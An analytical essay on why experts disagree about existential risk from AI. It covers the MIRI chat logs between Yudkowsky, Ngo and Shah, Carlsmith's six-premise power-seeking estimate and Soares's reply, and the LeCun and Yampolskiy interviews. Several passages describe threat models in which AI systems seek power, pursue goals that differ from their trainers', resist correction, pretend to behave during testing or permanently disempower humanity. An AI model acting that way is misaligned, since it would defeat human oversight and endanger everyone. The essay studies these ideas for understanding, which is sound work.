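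Ngo replied that he had once found it fairly compelling that AI would advance rapidly because humans had. Then he looked into how humans diverged from chimpanzees, concluded that a sharp cultural shift was part of the cause, and saw no reason to expect a similar shift when people train AI. Learning these details had left him less worried and moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky said that AI would have other advantages, because people can run more and more of it and human brains do not combine in that way, but he admitted that he was not sure how to turn this into a general argument.

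The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Patients accept a radiologist's diagnosis without learning to read scans, and Ngo and Shah could have accepted much of Yudkowsky's estimate on trust in the same way. We need to explain why they did not.

### The demand for predictions

When Yudkowsky said that something followed from his theory, Ngo considered himself in much the same position as if the financier George Soros had said that it followed from "reflexivity", Soros's theory that investors' beliefs change the markets they are about. It might follow, or the concept might be too loose for anything to follow from it. A full explanation would have been the best way to find out, but that seemed so difficult that Ngo asked instead for impressive advance predictions, which he did not think Soros could supply. He compared this to asking people to bet, which helps to separate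 real predictions from stories made up afterwards.

In the chat, Yudkowsky first offered the Apollo space programme as evidence for expected utility, since evolution had shaped humans to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. Ngo said he wanted a successful prediction that someone had made using the theory. Yudkowsky replied that there were few, because people had usually reached the same predictions earlier by shallower routes. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He argued that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, but critics dismiss it as common sense. In the same way, he said, expected utility predicts that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money.

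Ngo granted that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But he thought people easily exaggerate how well a beautiful theory fits the data they already have, and that almost the only reliable protection was to make predictions that could turn out false. He argued that if expected utility was as deep as Yudkowsky believed, it should have helped explain unexpected things, as numbers and probability had. Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction from probability theory. Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent measurements tend to form a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed too easy to him.

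Yudkowsky later argued that expected utility was more like calculus than like Newton's theory of gravity. The theory of gravity led to the discovery of Neptune, but nobody tests calculus by whether it can predict new planets. He thought Ngo should be asking how we know that real AI systems will end up close to the abstraction. Ngo agreed about calculus, because its use in mechanics is so clearly defined that there is little room for confusion, but he did not think the same was true of Yudkowsky's ideas about agents.

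Ngo had the stronger argument in this exchange. Mathematics does not need experimental successes, but the claim that trained machines will resemble the mathematics closely enough to kill everyone is empirical, and Yudkowsky's comparison with calculus does not support it.

Yudkowsky's more persuasive answer was practical. If he were lost in a forest, he would try to work out which way was north even without an experimentally tested theory of forests, and then walk with less confidence than if he had a map. He added that someone who refuses to theorise from two examples will rely on unstated theories instead. He also complained that critics demand predictions selectively. He said that much of Christiano's essay on how fast AI would take off explained why its theories need not fit the record of human evolution, and that Ngo had not held this against the essay.

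Ngo replied that he thought humanity was less lost than Yudkowsky did, so weaknesses in the theory implying it was lost mattered. The comparison to being lost in a forest without a map justifies acting on a best guess, but it gives less support to confidence as high as Yudkowsky's. He had just put the chance of being saved by a "miracle", a word the two men had understood differently, below 10 percent.

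Soares thought Yudkowsky and Ngo might have found a "meta-crux", a disagreement about which conclusions people may draw from which observations. It could explain why the same facts made Yudkowsky confident but left Ngo uncertain. Neither wanted to pursue it. After a five-minute break, they moved on to how governments would react to AI.

Yudkowsky's intuitions are also hard to test against later events. In November 2021 he told Shah that he did not expect "unelaborated" transformers, the type of network behind the language model GPT-3, to learn the engineering reasoning of a smart human from internet text before the world ended. By late 2026 language models were solving famous open problems in mathematics and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This seems to count against his intuition, but developers had added a great deal of other training by then, so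 he could say that these models were not unelaborated transformers. He had also told Ngo that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, so success in mathematics alone does not contradict him.

### Hopes that may not fit together

Yudkowsky tried to explain to Shah his sense that other people stayed hopeful by staying vague. Someone might propose an AI that "just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, they picture it handing over complete instructions for building molecular machines, and say it is powerful enough to save the world. When asked how safe it is, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof, and say it is very safe. They may never have imagined one AI with both properties. He compared them to alchemists who can keep hoping for a metal that shines like gold, is as hard as steel and heals itself like flesh, as long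 as they know nothing about what makes things shiny or hard.

He concluded from this that any consistent account of how a system works inside will give a less hopeful forecast than one that freely combines attractive features. He feared that this insight could only be "taught by a kind of life experience that's very hard to obtain", but simple arithmetic can show a good part of it. Suppose there are only three possible designs, with made-up scores out of ten.

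| Design | Power | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Someone who adds the best power score to the best safety score expects a total of 18, while the best real design reaches 11. The combined total can never be lower than the best real design's, because no design beats the top score in either column. The two can be equal if one design leads in both, a small correction made by a commenter in the discussion thread that MIRI opened in early 2022, after it had published the last of the logs.

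Shah accepted the principle but thought it showed very little. Anyone who freely combined the most hopeful features would put the chance of catastrophe at about zero, and Shah's estimate was already far above that. In the example, knowing that 18 is too high does not tell us whether the best real design scores 17 or 3.

He also denied that he reasoned this way. He asked what developers select for in training and predicted that the system would have those properties. Similarly, a breeder who has bred only the calmest dogs for twenty generations can expect calm puppies without knowing anything about canine brains. Yudkowsky offered human evolution as a counterexample. It selected very strictly for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who build moon rockets and don't care much about how many descendants they have. An AI might likewise acquire goals that match its trainers' wishes only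 under the conditions of training. Shah agreed that this could happen, but not that it almost certainly would.

A commenter in the thread who sided with Yudkowsky brought up Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining ranked votes among three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. The commenter had not believed it until a discussion forced them to write out a complete voting rule, and they found they could not make the one they had imagined. So an exercise can sometimes teach what a bare statement does not. But anyone who doubts the lesson can also check the proof of Arrow's theorem, and Yudkowsky had no such proof for AI.

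The commenter argued that leaving out details can only make a problem look easier, because each forgotten constraint makes more solutions seem possible. Shah agreed that this would be a serious worry if he were searching through designs for one that worked. He thought he was instead estimating which of many possible worlds was the real one, and that in such estimates, leaving out details makes a person too hopeful only if they already lean toward hope.

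Suppose survival needs two things to go right, and each has a 50 percent chance. Someone who treats them as independent will estimate a 25 percent chance of both. The true chance is zero if each rules out the other, and 50 percent if they always occur together. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether power and safety conflict in real AI systems. People can investigate that without sharing anyone's intuitions.

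Yudkowsky believed that nearly all the errors make things turn out worse than expected. When engineers are wrong about a rocket, he said, they do not discover that the steel was stronger than they thought and the rocket came back with fewer scratches. He wanted people to be pessimistic enough that good surprises would be as common as bad ones. Shah had already read Yudkowsky's essays on rockets and computer security. He offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail, but withdrew the offer when he realised that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone.

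Yudkowsky said he could sometimes make progress by pointing out the flaw in a particular proposal, but if people could not see the warning signs of what kind of story they were in, he did not know how to change them "by talking at them". Soares described the optimists less dramatically, as people who were not sure this was one of the hard cases, since many things work out easily and people rarely notice when they do.

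### One future or many

In MIRI's 2022 thread, a commenter called Vaniver wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a complete picture of the world, on his "mainline", while others often said things that were merely not absurd. A mainline is the future someone mainly expects, pictured in enough detail to answer further questions about it.

Vaniver's example came from the discussion of governments. Yudkowsky had argued that they would handle AI incompetently, citing the US drug regulator, which had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests. Ngo said that one could also conclude from the pandemic that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk. Yudkowsky took this as a forecast and called it absurdly optimistic. Ngo explained that he had meant it mainly to show that Yudkowsky had picked the gloomy reading of the evidence, not as a forecast.

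Shah was baffled that anyone would make a mainline their ideal. He said he considered many possible futures and judged how likely an event was by adding up the probabilities of the futures in which it happened. Talking only about the mainline sounded to him like keeping one hypothesis and throwing away the rest. The arithmetic supports his worry. If a holiday plan has ten independent parts and each is 80 percent likely to go as expected, there is only about an 11 percent chance that they all will.

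Soares answered that the critics were worried instead about incompatible properties. Nobody can hold thousands of complete futures in mind, so people keep track of properties and may lose sight of which ones are incompatible. He gave the example of someone who says they can picture a number that is both odd and even. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd does not help them, because they have to produce one number that is both. Similarly, he wanted the optimists to describe at least one hopeful future in full.

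John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, compared this to checking a mathematical model. Before proving anything from a set of conditions, he looks for one example, even an improbable one, that meets them all, which shows that the conditions don't contradict each other. Shah agreed that the technique was useful and said he had given a fairly concrete answer every time someone asked for one. The log partly supports this claim. Shah had described a training scheme in which two copies of an AI debate and a human picks the better answer, in enough detail that someone could have coded a very inefficient version. Yudkowsky said he had never got anything so concrete from Christiano.

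Much of this dispute was therefore about the word "mainline", since both sides saw the value of concrete examples and a mainline in Wentworth's sense did not need to be likely. Christiano identified a more stubborn disagreement, pointing out that Yudkowsky has many views about regularities that should hold in *every* plausible future. Vaniver illustrated such a regularity with apples. Their price is hard to predict, but it is easy to predict that the number sold will equal the number bought. A story of the future in which 100 apples are sold and 90 are bought is wrong, however uncertain everything else may be.

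Yudkowsky thinks hopeful stories about AI break rules of this kind. Someone who does not believe in such a rule thinks these stories are only as unlikely as any other detailed story. To resolve this disagreement, the two sides need evidence for the rule, which Ngo had been asking for from the start. They will not resolve it by each describing the future they think most likely.

### How the participants explained the impasse

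At the end of the second log, Ngo wrote that he had not changed his mind much yet but expected to shift somewhat once he had absorbed Yudkowsky's views. In a comment dated 12 November 2021, which MIRI printed at the end of the final log, he said that the debate had moved him about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be to coordinate to ensure alignment. He did not find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he thought Yudkowsky relied on them more than they justified.

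The arguments about governments drew on public events that Ngo could examine himself, such as the pandemic, the mortgage crisis of 2007 and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The arguments about intelligence relied much more on Yudkowsky's trained judgment. We would expect this pattern if tacit knowledge is hard to pass on, but also if Yudkowsky's case about intelligence was weaker than his case about governments.

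Ngo blamed the impasse on different attitudes towards high-level abstractions, which he found hard even to pin down. He saw the same obstacle in the earlier debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and expected further debate to run into it. He proposed that people try to "inhabit" Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to work out its conclusions for themselves, and then find new explanations that would lead to clearer cruxes.

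Christiano gave more weight to communication. In a reply to Vaniver, he saw moderate differences in how he and Yudkowsky thought and a large difference in how they communicated, which he put down partly to different skills, tastes and standards for discussion. He said that he too had a complete picture of the world, in the form of probabilities, and felt that it answered a much broader set of questions than Yudkowsky's did. He was also somewhat sceptical of Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the future and felt that Yudkowsky was overselling it, which had drawn him into the discussion. Vaniver had asked why other people *sounded* less coherent than Yudkowsky, so Christiano was not directly explaining why the two sides failed to agree.

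Some of the trouble certainly came from how the participants talked to each other. Issawiki's notes on the MIRI conversations say that the second log has too much discussion of principles, and that Ngo seldom stated his own opinions, which made it hard to see what prompted his questions. Yudkowsky was surprised at how badly he had stuck to concrete details after saying that he wanted to. But Shah's case suggests that clearer communication would not have closed the gap. He and the MIRI researchers cleared up several misunderstandings, and he could describe their position acceptably, yet he still did not see why they were so sure.

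Ngo's proposal came closer than anything else in these exchanges to the apprenticeship that Yudkowsky thought real science requires. The risk is that people get quicker at applying a view with practice even if it is false, as someone who spent a year learning astrology would. Ngo's safeguard is that whoever inhabits the view has to come back with explanations that outsiders can examine. If they come back only more confident, outsiders will be no better able to tell whether they have learned something or merely been converted.

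## Disagreement over who has to prove what

Shah and MIRI disagreed partly about how much one can infer about the chance of disaster from the lack of a safety guarantee. Lacking a guarantee is different from having evidence of disaster, and debaters often disagree about which matters. This is a disagreement about the burden of proof, the rule that decides which side loses if neither proves its case.

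Suppose Ann and Bob both think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Ann says nobody has shown that AI is dangerous, and Bob says nobody has shown that it is safe. Both are right, and each can claim to have won. More evidence about AI might change their estimate, but it would not settle which of them has to prove their case.

### Three standards

Ann's rule is familiar from science, where whoever makes an unprecedented claim has to prove it. If a physicist reports a new particle, colleagues can doubt it until the evidence is strong, and a 5 percent chance that the particle exists would be far too low to persuade them.

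Bob thinks like a safety engineer. A bridge's builder has to show that it will stand. An inspector can keep it closed without proving that it will fall, because even a 5 percent chance of collapse would be far too high.

A decision theorist would recommend a precaution whenever it prevents an expected loss greater than its cost, without requiring proof from either side. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a precaution costs, and the precaution would halve the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 25 times its cost. It would be worth taking at any risk above 0.2 percent. If it cost 200 times as much, that threshold would rise to 40 percent. So someone at 5 percent could consistently support safety tests and oppose a far more costly halt to AI research.

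### The case for each burden

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2023 collaboration explained why the concerned side seems to carry the burden of proof. Nobody has ever built an AI as generally capable as a person. No technology has been able to kill everyone (the commenter thought some people would survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic). Factories and supply chains have never been automated enough to run without people. A sceptic can point to this record, while anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain why the future will be different, and that explanation tends to have many steps.

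Another commenter agreed but thought this was still a problem for the concerned side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and forecasters get no extra credit for defending a difficult position. The commenter had learned this caution from academic philosophy, which is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince their authors but not the rest of the field.

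LeCun, who argued the sceptical side in Toronto, also points to past false alarms. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he recalled that people had expected electricity to kill everyone and train passengers to be unable to breathe above 50 kilometres an hour. In May 2026 he still saw nothing "qualitatively different" about AI, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). These false alarms are good evidence that people overreact to new technology, but weaker evidence about extinction, because anyone alive to consult the record will find that humanity has survived, however large the past risks were.

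The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration began the summary of their own position by saying that survival "requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". A commenter noticed that the sceptics left this point out when they summarised the concerned position, although each group generally described the other's arguments well. Leaving it out makes only the concerned side's argument seem to depend on many steps. Someone who expects a good outcome may also be relying on several developments, such as researchers learning to align AI, careless companies adopting their methods, and testers catching systems that only pretend to behave.

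The concerned side also argues that people may not get a second chance to make AI safe. Engineers made bridges safer by studying the ones that fell. But an AI whose goals conflicted with people's might work against their efforts to correct it, and then they could not rely on trial and error. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasted losing control of an AI that makes plans with an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

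### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to measure how demanding the argument for catastrophe is. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

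| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
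| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and said he would probably add a point or two for scenarios that did not fit all six premises. He called the number highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises.

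Two commenters on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* disagreed about whether its 5 percent estimate of a disaster by 2070 was cautious, and each thought the other's side had more to justify. One, called Rob, pointed out that the estimate meant being 95 percent confident that no such disaster would happen by then, which seemed far too confident. The other objected that the two outcomes are not symmetrical, because most things as specific as humans building an AI that outmanoeuvres them and permanently takes their power never happen.

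Rob also asked what evidence could raise the estimate if the current evidence did not. Carlsmith answered that it could be raised by a large, established body of experts with well-tested models, as in climate science, or by a record of people correctly predicting such catastrophes decades ahead. He compared the situation to hearing a prediction from someone who has been wrong 99 times out of 100, which listeners should give a low probability even if it is about to come true. The comparison supports Carlsmith only if warnings about AI belong with a long series of failed predictions, which the concerned side would deny.

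### When multiplying steps misleads

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that Carlsmith's method had pushed his estimate down. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step of an argument a probability near 50 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of *n* steps then gives about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Soares noticed that the 5 percent estimate lies between these figures and worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided the argument. Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

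Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a version with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. This is a weak check because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and put the chance of avoiding it at 95 percent. Soares was not reassured, because in that version humanity is safe if any one of the steps towards disaster fails. Someone in the habit of answering near 50 percent would still get about a 63 in 64 chance of safety over six steps.

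Soares wanted Carlsmith to consider an argument in which survival requires several things at once. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which Soares said were not his real numbers, the chance of all three is 22.5 percent. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a similar complaint, that asking how people could avoid catastrophe may produce lower estimates of the risk than asking how they could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

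Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if at least one of Soares's three conditions was not met. If it had a 30 percent chance in those cases, its total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46 percent. Leaving out other ways to survive overstates the risk, and leaving out other ways to fail has the opposite effect.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive AI. Progress might stall, people might ban the research, alignment might succeed, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The risk is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 20 percent chance of saving humanity once the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, pointed out that the list may be incomplete, so the method gives an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accepted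 this in principle but compared their method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, where the real reason is usually one that someone thought of. However, hosts can draw up that list from long experience of absent guests, which has no equivalent for surviving superintelligence.

Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound on the risk, because some catastrophes would not satisfy all his premises. He doubted that these accounted for more than half of the risk. If he was right, including them would at most double his estimate.

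Soares's own estimates offer a test of how much splitting matters. He gave the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then quickly estimated the six premises at 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, or 69 percent overall. Doubling the number of premises lowered his answer by 8 percentage points, so the bias seems real, but it is small compared with the gap between his 69 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent on the same six premises.

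By splitting the argument into premises, Soares and Carlsmith found where to look for their disagreement. Soares's total probability is about thirteen times Carlsmith's, and their differences on two premises account for a factor of more than five. Soares put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build at 90 percent, and Carlsmith put it at 40 percent. For the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a complete loss of human power, their estimates were 95 and 40 percent, respectively.

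They made some progress on the second of those premises. Soares thought an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also kill everyone, so people would get few warnings. He expected them to waste any they got, as he thought they were wasting the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but thought the reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also instructive. He imagined an AI that killed 50 million people before the world stopped it by turning off the internet, and he expected bans and threats of war to follow. Soares accepted that this might be enough, but thought an AI was unlikely to do that much damage without killing everyone.

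Splitting a claim into steps can mislead badly when the steps share a cause. Suppose a disaster requires three failures, and AI developers are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, each failure independently has a 90 percent chance of happening. If they are careful, each has a 10 percent chance. Each failure therefore has a 50 percent chance overall, and someone who multiplies the three chances together gets 12.5 percent. The correct answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5 percent, almost three times as much.

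Multiplication still works if the forecaster updates after each failure. Once the first failure has happened, the developers are probably careless, so the second failure is 82 percent likely, and after that the third is 89 percent likely. Multiplying 50, 82 and 89 percent gives the right answer. Carlsmith had warned that people find this kind of updating difficult, and he told Soares that he was considering changing the probability of his own fifth premise because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might also tend to be worlds where humanity lost everything. Doubling that probability to 80 percent would bring his total to about 10 percent.

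Other claims do need several separate things to happen. Carlsmith's example was the prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who treats that as a single vivid story will overestimate its probability. A commenter on the draft report said that good forecasters often break geopolitical questions into steps, because people tend to overestimate the chance that, say, a skirmish will lead to war.

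Separate steps also let readers revise part of an estimate, which they can't do with a single unexplained number. A commenter on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* later ridiculed Carlsmith for giving only an 80 percent chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. This misstates his second premise, which was about strong incentives to build systems with all three properties he had listed. The other 20 percent mainly covered the possibility that more specialised systems would do the work instead. Still, a reader who now considers the first two premises certain can change them to 100 percent, keep the rest, and get 9.9 percent.

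### A route to disaster or a guarantee of safety

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, gave separate interviews to the podcaster Lex Fridman. LeCun said that stories of AI catastrophe rest on assumptions that are mostly false. He expected people to build systems about as smart as a cat first, then improve them gradually and learn to add guardrails, rather than switch on a superintelligence at a single moment. If one system went rogue, he said, well-behaved systems could police it. He also thought that an AI would want to dominate people only if someone built that desire into it. He said that baboons and wolves have the desire to dominate because they are social animals, while orangutans lack it despite being almost as smart as humans.

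LeCun argued as though his opponents had to provide a plausible route to disaster that survived his objections, though he did not literally ask for one. He offered no guarantee of safety in return, saying in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that nobody would have a mathematical proof that the guardrails worked and that people would correct them when they failed. He compared this to the turbojet, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of fine-tuning without discovering a general principle of safety.

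Roman Yampolskiy wanted a guarantee of safety. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He said people would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug, on their first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. He added that testers may catch an AI lying but cannot rule out that it will turn against people later.

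Fridman repeatedly asked Yampolskiy how AI would kill everyone. Yampolskiy mentioned nanotechnology, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, but he did not find the question interesting, because his answer only showed how he would do it himself. He argued that squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods that humans could use. He has a point, since a chess beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will decide the game. But the beginner can look up how such games usually end. Fridman also had a practical reason for asking, since a danger is easier to defend against if people can describe it.

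Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up. If AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century. At 1 in 100 a year, the chance drops to 37 percent. But Fridman introduced him as someone who puts the risk at 99.99 percent or more. To reach 99.99 percent within a century, the risk would have to average nearly 9 percent a year. Most bugs do not kill everyone, so the claim that complex software always has bugs does not support such a high figure.

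LeCun's turbojet comparison has the same gap. Engineers could spend decades improving jet engines because humanity survived every failure. If an early failure of AI could be final, people would not have those decades. Whether it is reasonable to demand a guarantee, as Yampolskiy does, or to do without one, as LeCun does, therefore depends on whether people can recover from AI's failures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to map the reasoning of Fridman's guests, reached a similar conclusion. It found that both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but differ about how fast its capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures.

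### What a burden of proof can settle

A juror who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the defendant is guilty should vote to acquit, because the law requires much stronger evidence to convict. The juror should still think the defendant is probably guilty, because the burden of proof applies only to the verdict.

The probability of an AI catastrophe and the probability of no AI catastrophe have to add up to 100 percent, and a rule about who must prove what cannot determine how that total is divided between them.

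Carlsmith made a similar distinction in reply to Rob. He agreed that it was "conservative" to focus on his higher estimates, but he kept the question of what to focus on separate from his best guess. He saw a risk that people would report low numbers to avoid sounding alarmist, or high numbers to be on the safe side. Debaters who do either tell their opponents less about what they actually believe.

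The sceptics' rule is partly right about probabilities, since a very specific and unprecedented event should usually start with a low one. But how low depends on the reference class, and the probability should then move a little with each relevant piece of evidence. Someone who treats the rule as a burden of proof may instead keep the probability close to zero until the case is complete, ignoring all evidence that falls short of proof.

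Even for decisions, a burden of proof can fail if people apply it to one step at a time. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, whom Cappelen and colleagues were answering, raised this problem for the precautionary principle, which tells decision-makers to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If the risk from AI builds up slowly, each development may add too little danger to justify forbidding it. Suppose a regulator blocks any new system that adds more than a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. A hundred systems that each add 0.1 percent would all pass, but together they would create a risk of about 9.5 percent.

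The decision-theoretic approach also goes wrong when people treat the loss from extinction as unlimited, because any credence above zero then justifies any precaution, and a sceptic would have to prove that the risk is exactly zero. The approach is useful only when people put a limit on the loss and count what they would give up by building AI more slowly, such as earlier cures for disease.

With those limits, opponents can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk. In the 2023 collaboration, the median starting estimate was 25 percent among the concerned participants and 0.1 percent among the sceptics. Suppose again that a precaution would halve the risk. At those estimates, it is worth taking if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than 8 times the burden of the precaution for the concerned participant, or more than 2,000 times for the sceptic. Both should accept the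 precaution if the ratio is above 2,000. If it is between 8 and 2,000, the right decision depends on which of them has the better estimate.

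## Words and assumptions the two sides did not share

Several observers of the AI debates, and some of the debaters, thought the speakers often used one word for different claims or answered different questions without realising it. If so, some of their estimates were not comparable, and part of the dispute was a misunderstanding that should have shrunk once the speakers noticed it.

### Two mix-ups in a chat log

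In their second log, Ngo and Yudkowsky misunderstood each other over the word "miracle". Yudkowsky had said that humanity's last hope was that the future is often surprising, and that people should keep their minds open for a miracle they had not thought of. Ngo took a miracle to be an event of negligible probability, so he did not read this as practical advice. Yudkowsky replied that events of truly negligible probability "are not much use in plans". He meant a favourable development that his own model of AI did not predict, and he wanted people to be ready for one.

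Ngo found the remark in the earlier transcript and asked how likely such a rescue was. Yudkowsky put it below 10 percent, but said this was largely because people seemed too unprepared to benefit from a miracle if one came. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed, at least about how AI systems think.

A minute later Yudkowsky identified a remaining difference, which was that Ngo seemed to expect some exception to Yudkowsky's claims about how capable AIs pursue goals. Yudkowsky's model ruled out such an exception and Ngo's did not, so Yudkowsky would call it a miracle. Ngo said this was partly correct, though he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky could be wrong. Clearing up the word "miracle" had taken about ten minutes and helped them locate their disagreement, but did not resolve it.

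Yudkowsky and Ngo also misunderstood each other over the word "you" in their exchange about honour. When Yudkowsky said that *you* could see honour as helping to steer towards an outcome, he meant an outside observer, but Ngo thought he meant the honourable person. Ngo noticed the misunderstanding after they had argued for several minutes about whether people need to understand their own motives. They changed the subject soon afterwards, so it is unclear how much they would still have disagreed.

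### Five changes of subject in Toronto

Ngo could search a transcript and ask Yudkowsky what he meant, but the four speakers in Toronto had less chance to do either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, later listed five ways the two teams had talked past each other.

The debaters differed on whether to count people's efforts to solve the problem when judging the risk. LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because researchers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that researchers would do that work. Byrnes compared this to fires in cities. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread through whole cities any more, but a fire chief has to worry about them constantly because the fire department's work keeps them rare. He thought this difference caused only a little of the confusion.

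The speakers also kept arguing about dates and about large language models, although the motion was only that AI research and development poses an existential threat. To show that a distant threat can still be existential, Byrnes remarked that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. By his account, Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, and saw language models as a good reason to think so. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in the same period, but through other methods, such as his own research programme. Mitchell expected both approaches to fail and expected no dangerous AI in the foreseeable future. On timing, LeCun was closer to his opponents than to his partner.

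All four speakers drifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. These are separate questions, since a person can think alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting to ban alcohol. Mitchell also argued that even discussing extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that she was assuming the motion is false without giving any reason to think so. He also complained that both teams chose arguments partly for the mood they created, which may help win a debate but does not help anyone find the truth.

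People who agree completely can seem far apart if it's unclear what dates and safety efforts they have in mind. Suppose Ann and Bob both think that superhuman AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90 percent chance of arriving eventually. They also agree that its arrival would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if nobody worked on safety, and a 10 percent chance given the work they expect. When asked about the risk, each could give any of four answers, depending on which period they consider and whether they count the expected safety work.

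| | If nobody works on safety | Given the work they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2050 | 20% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI that arrives at any time | 45% | 9% |

If Ann answers 45 percent and Bob answers 4 percent, they appear to differ by a factor of eleven without disagreeing about anything. Real opponents can be much further apart. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups' medians started 250-fold apart even though everyone used the same definition of catastrophe.

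Byrnes did not think confusion was the main problem either. He thought he and LeCun disagreed mostly because LeCun believed he knew, in outline, how to build a human-level AI that would stay subservient. Byrnes had studied the proposal and expected it to produce an AI that pursued its own interests. Much of the rest of their disagreement depended on this. For example, LeCun's idea that good AIs could police bad ones works only if somebody knows how to build a powerful AI that is good.

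The disagreement with Mitchell was partly about what counts as evidence. Byrnes thought she wanted a mathematical model already tested against data. He responded with the example of astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships approach the Earth. He argued that nobody would have a tested model of what the aliens would do, but it would be wrong to call the danger negligible. Two people could understand this example the same way and still disagree about whether it justifies worrying about AI.

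### What "AGI" and "normal" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common term in these debates, but it has no agreed definition. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used it for AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Other people use it for AI that can do most of an ordinary person's mental work, which is a lower bar. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 under this lower bar may picture the same future as someone who expects it in 2040 under Field's definition. Narayanan and Kapoor think people may not be able to tell when somebody has built AGI, partly because the concept is so imprecise.

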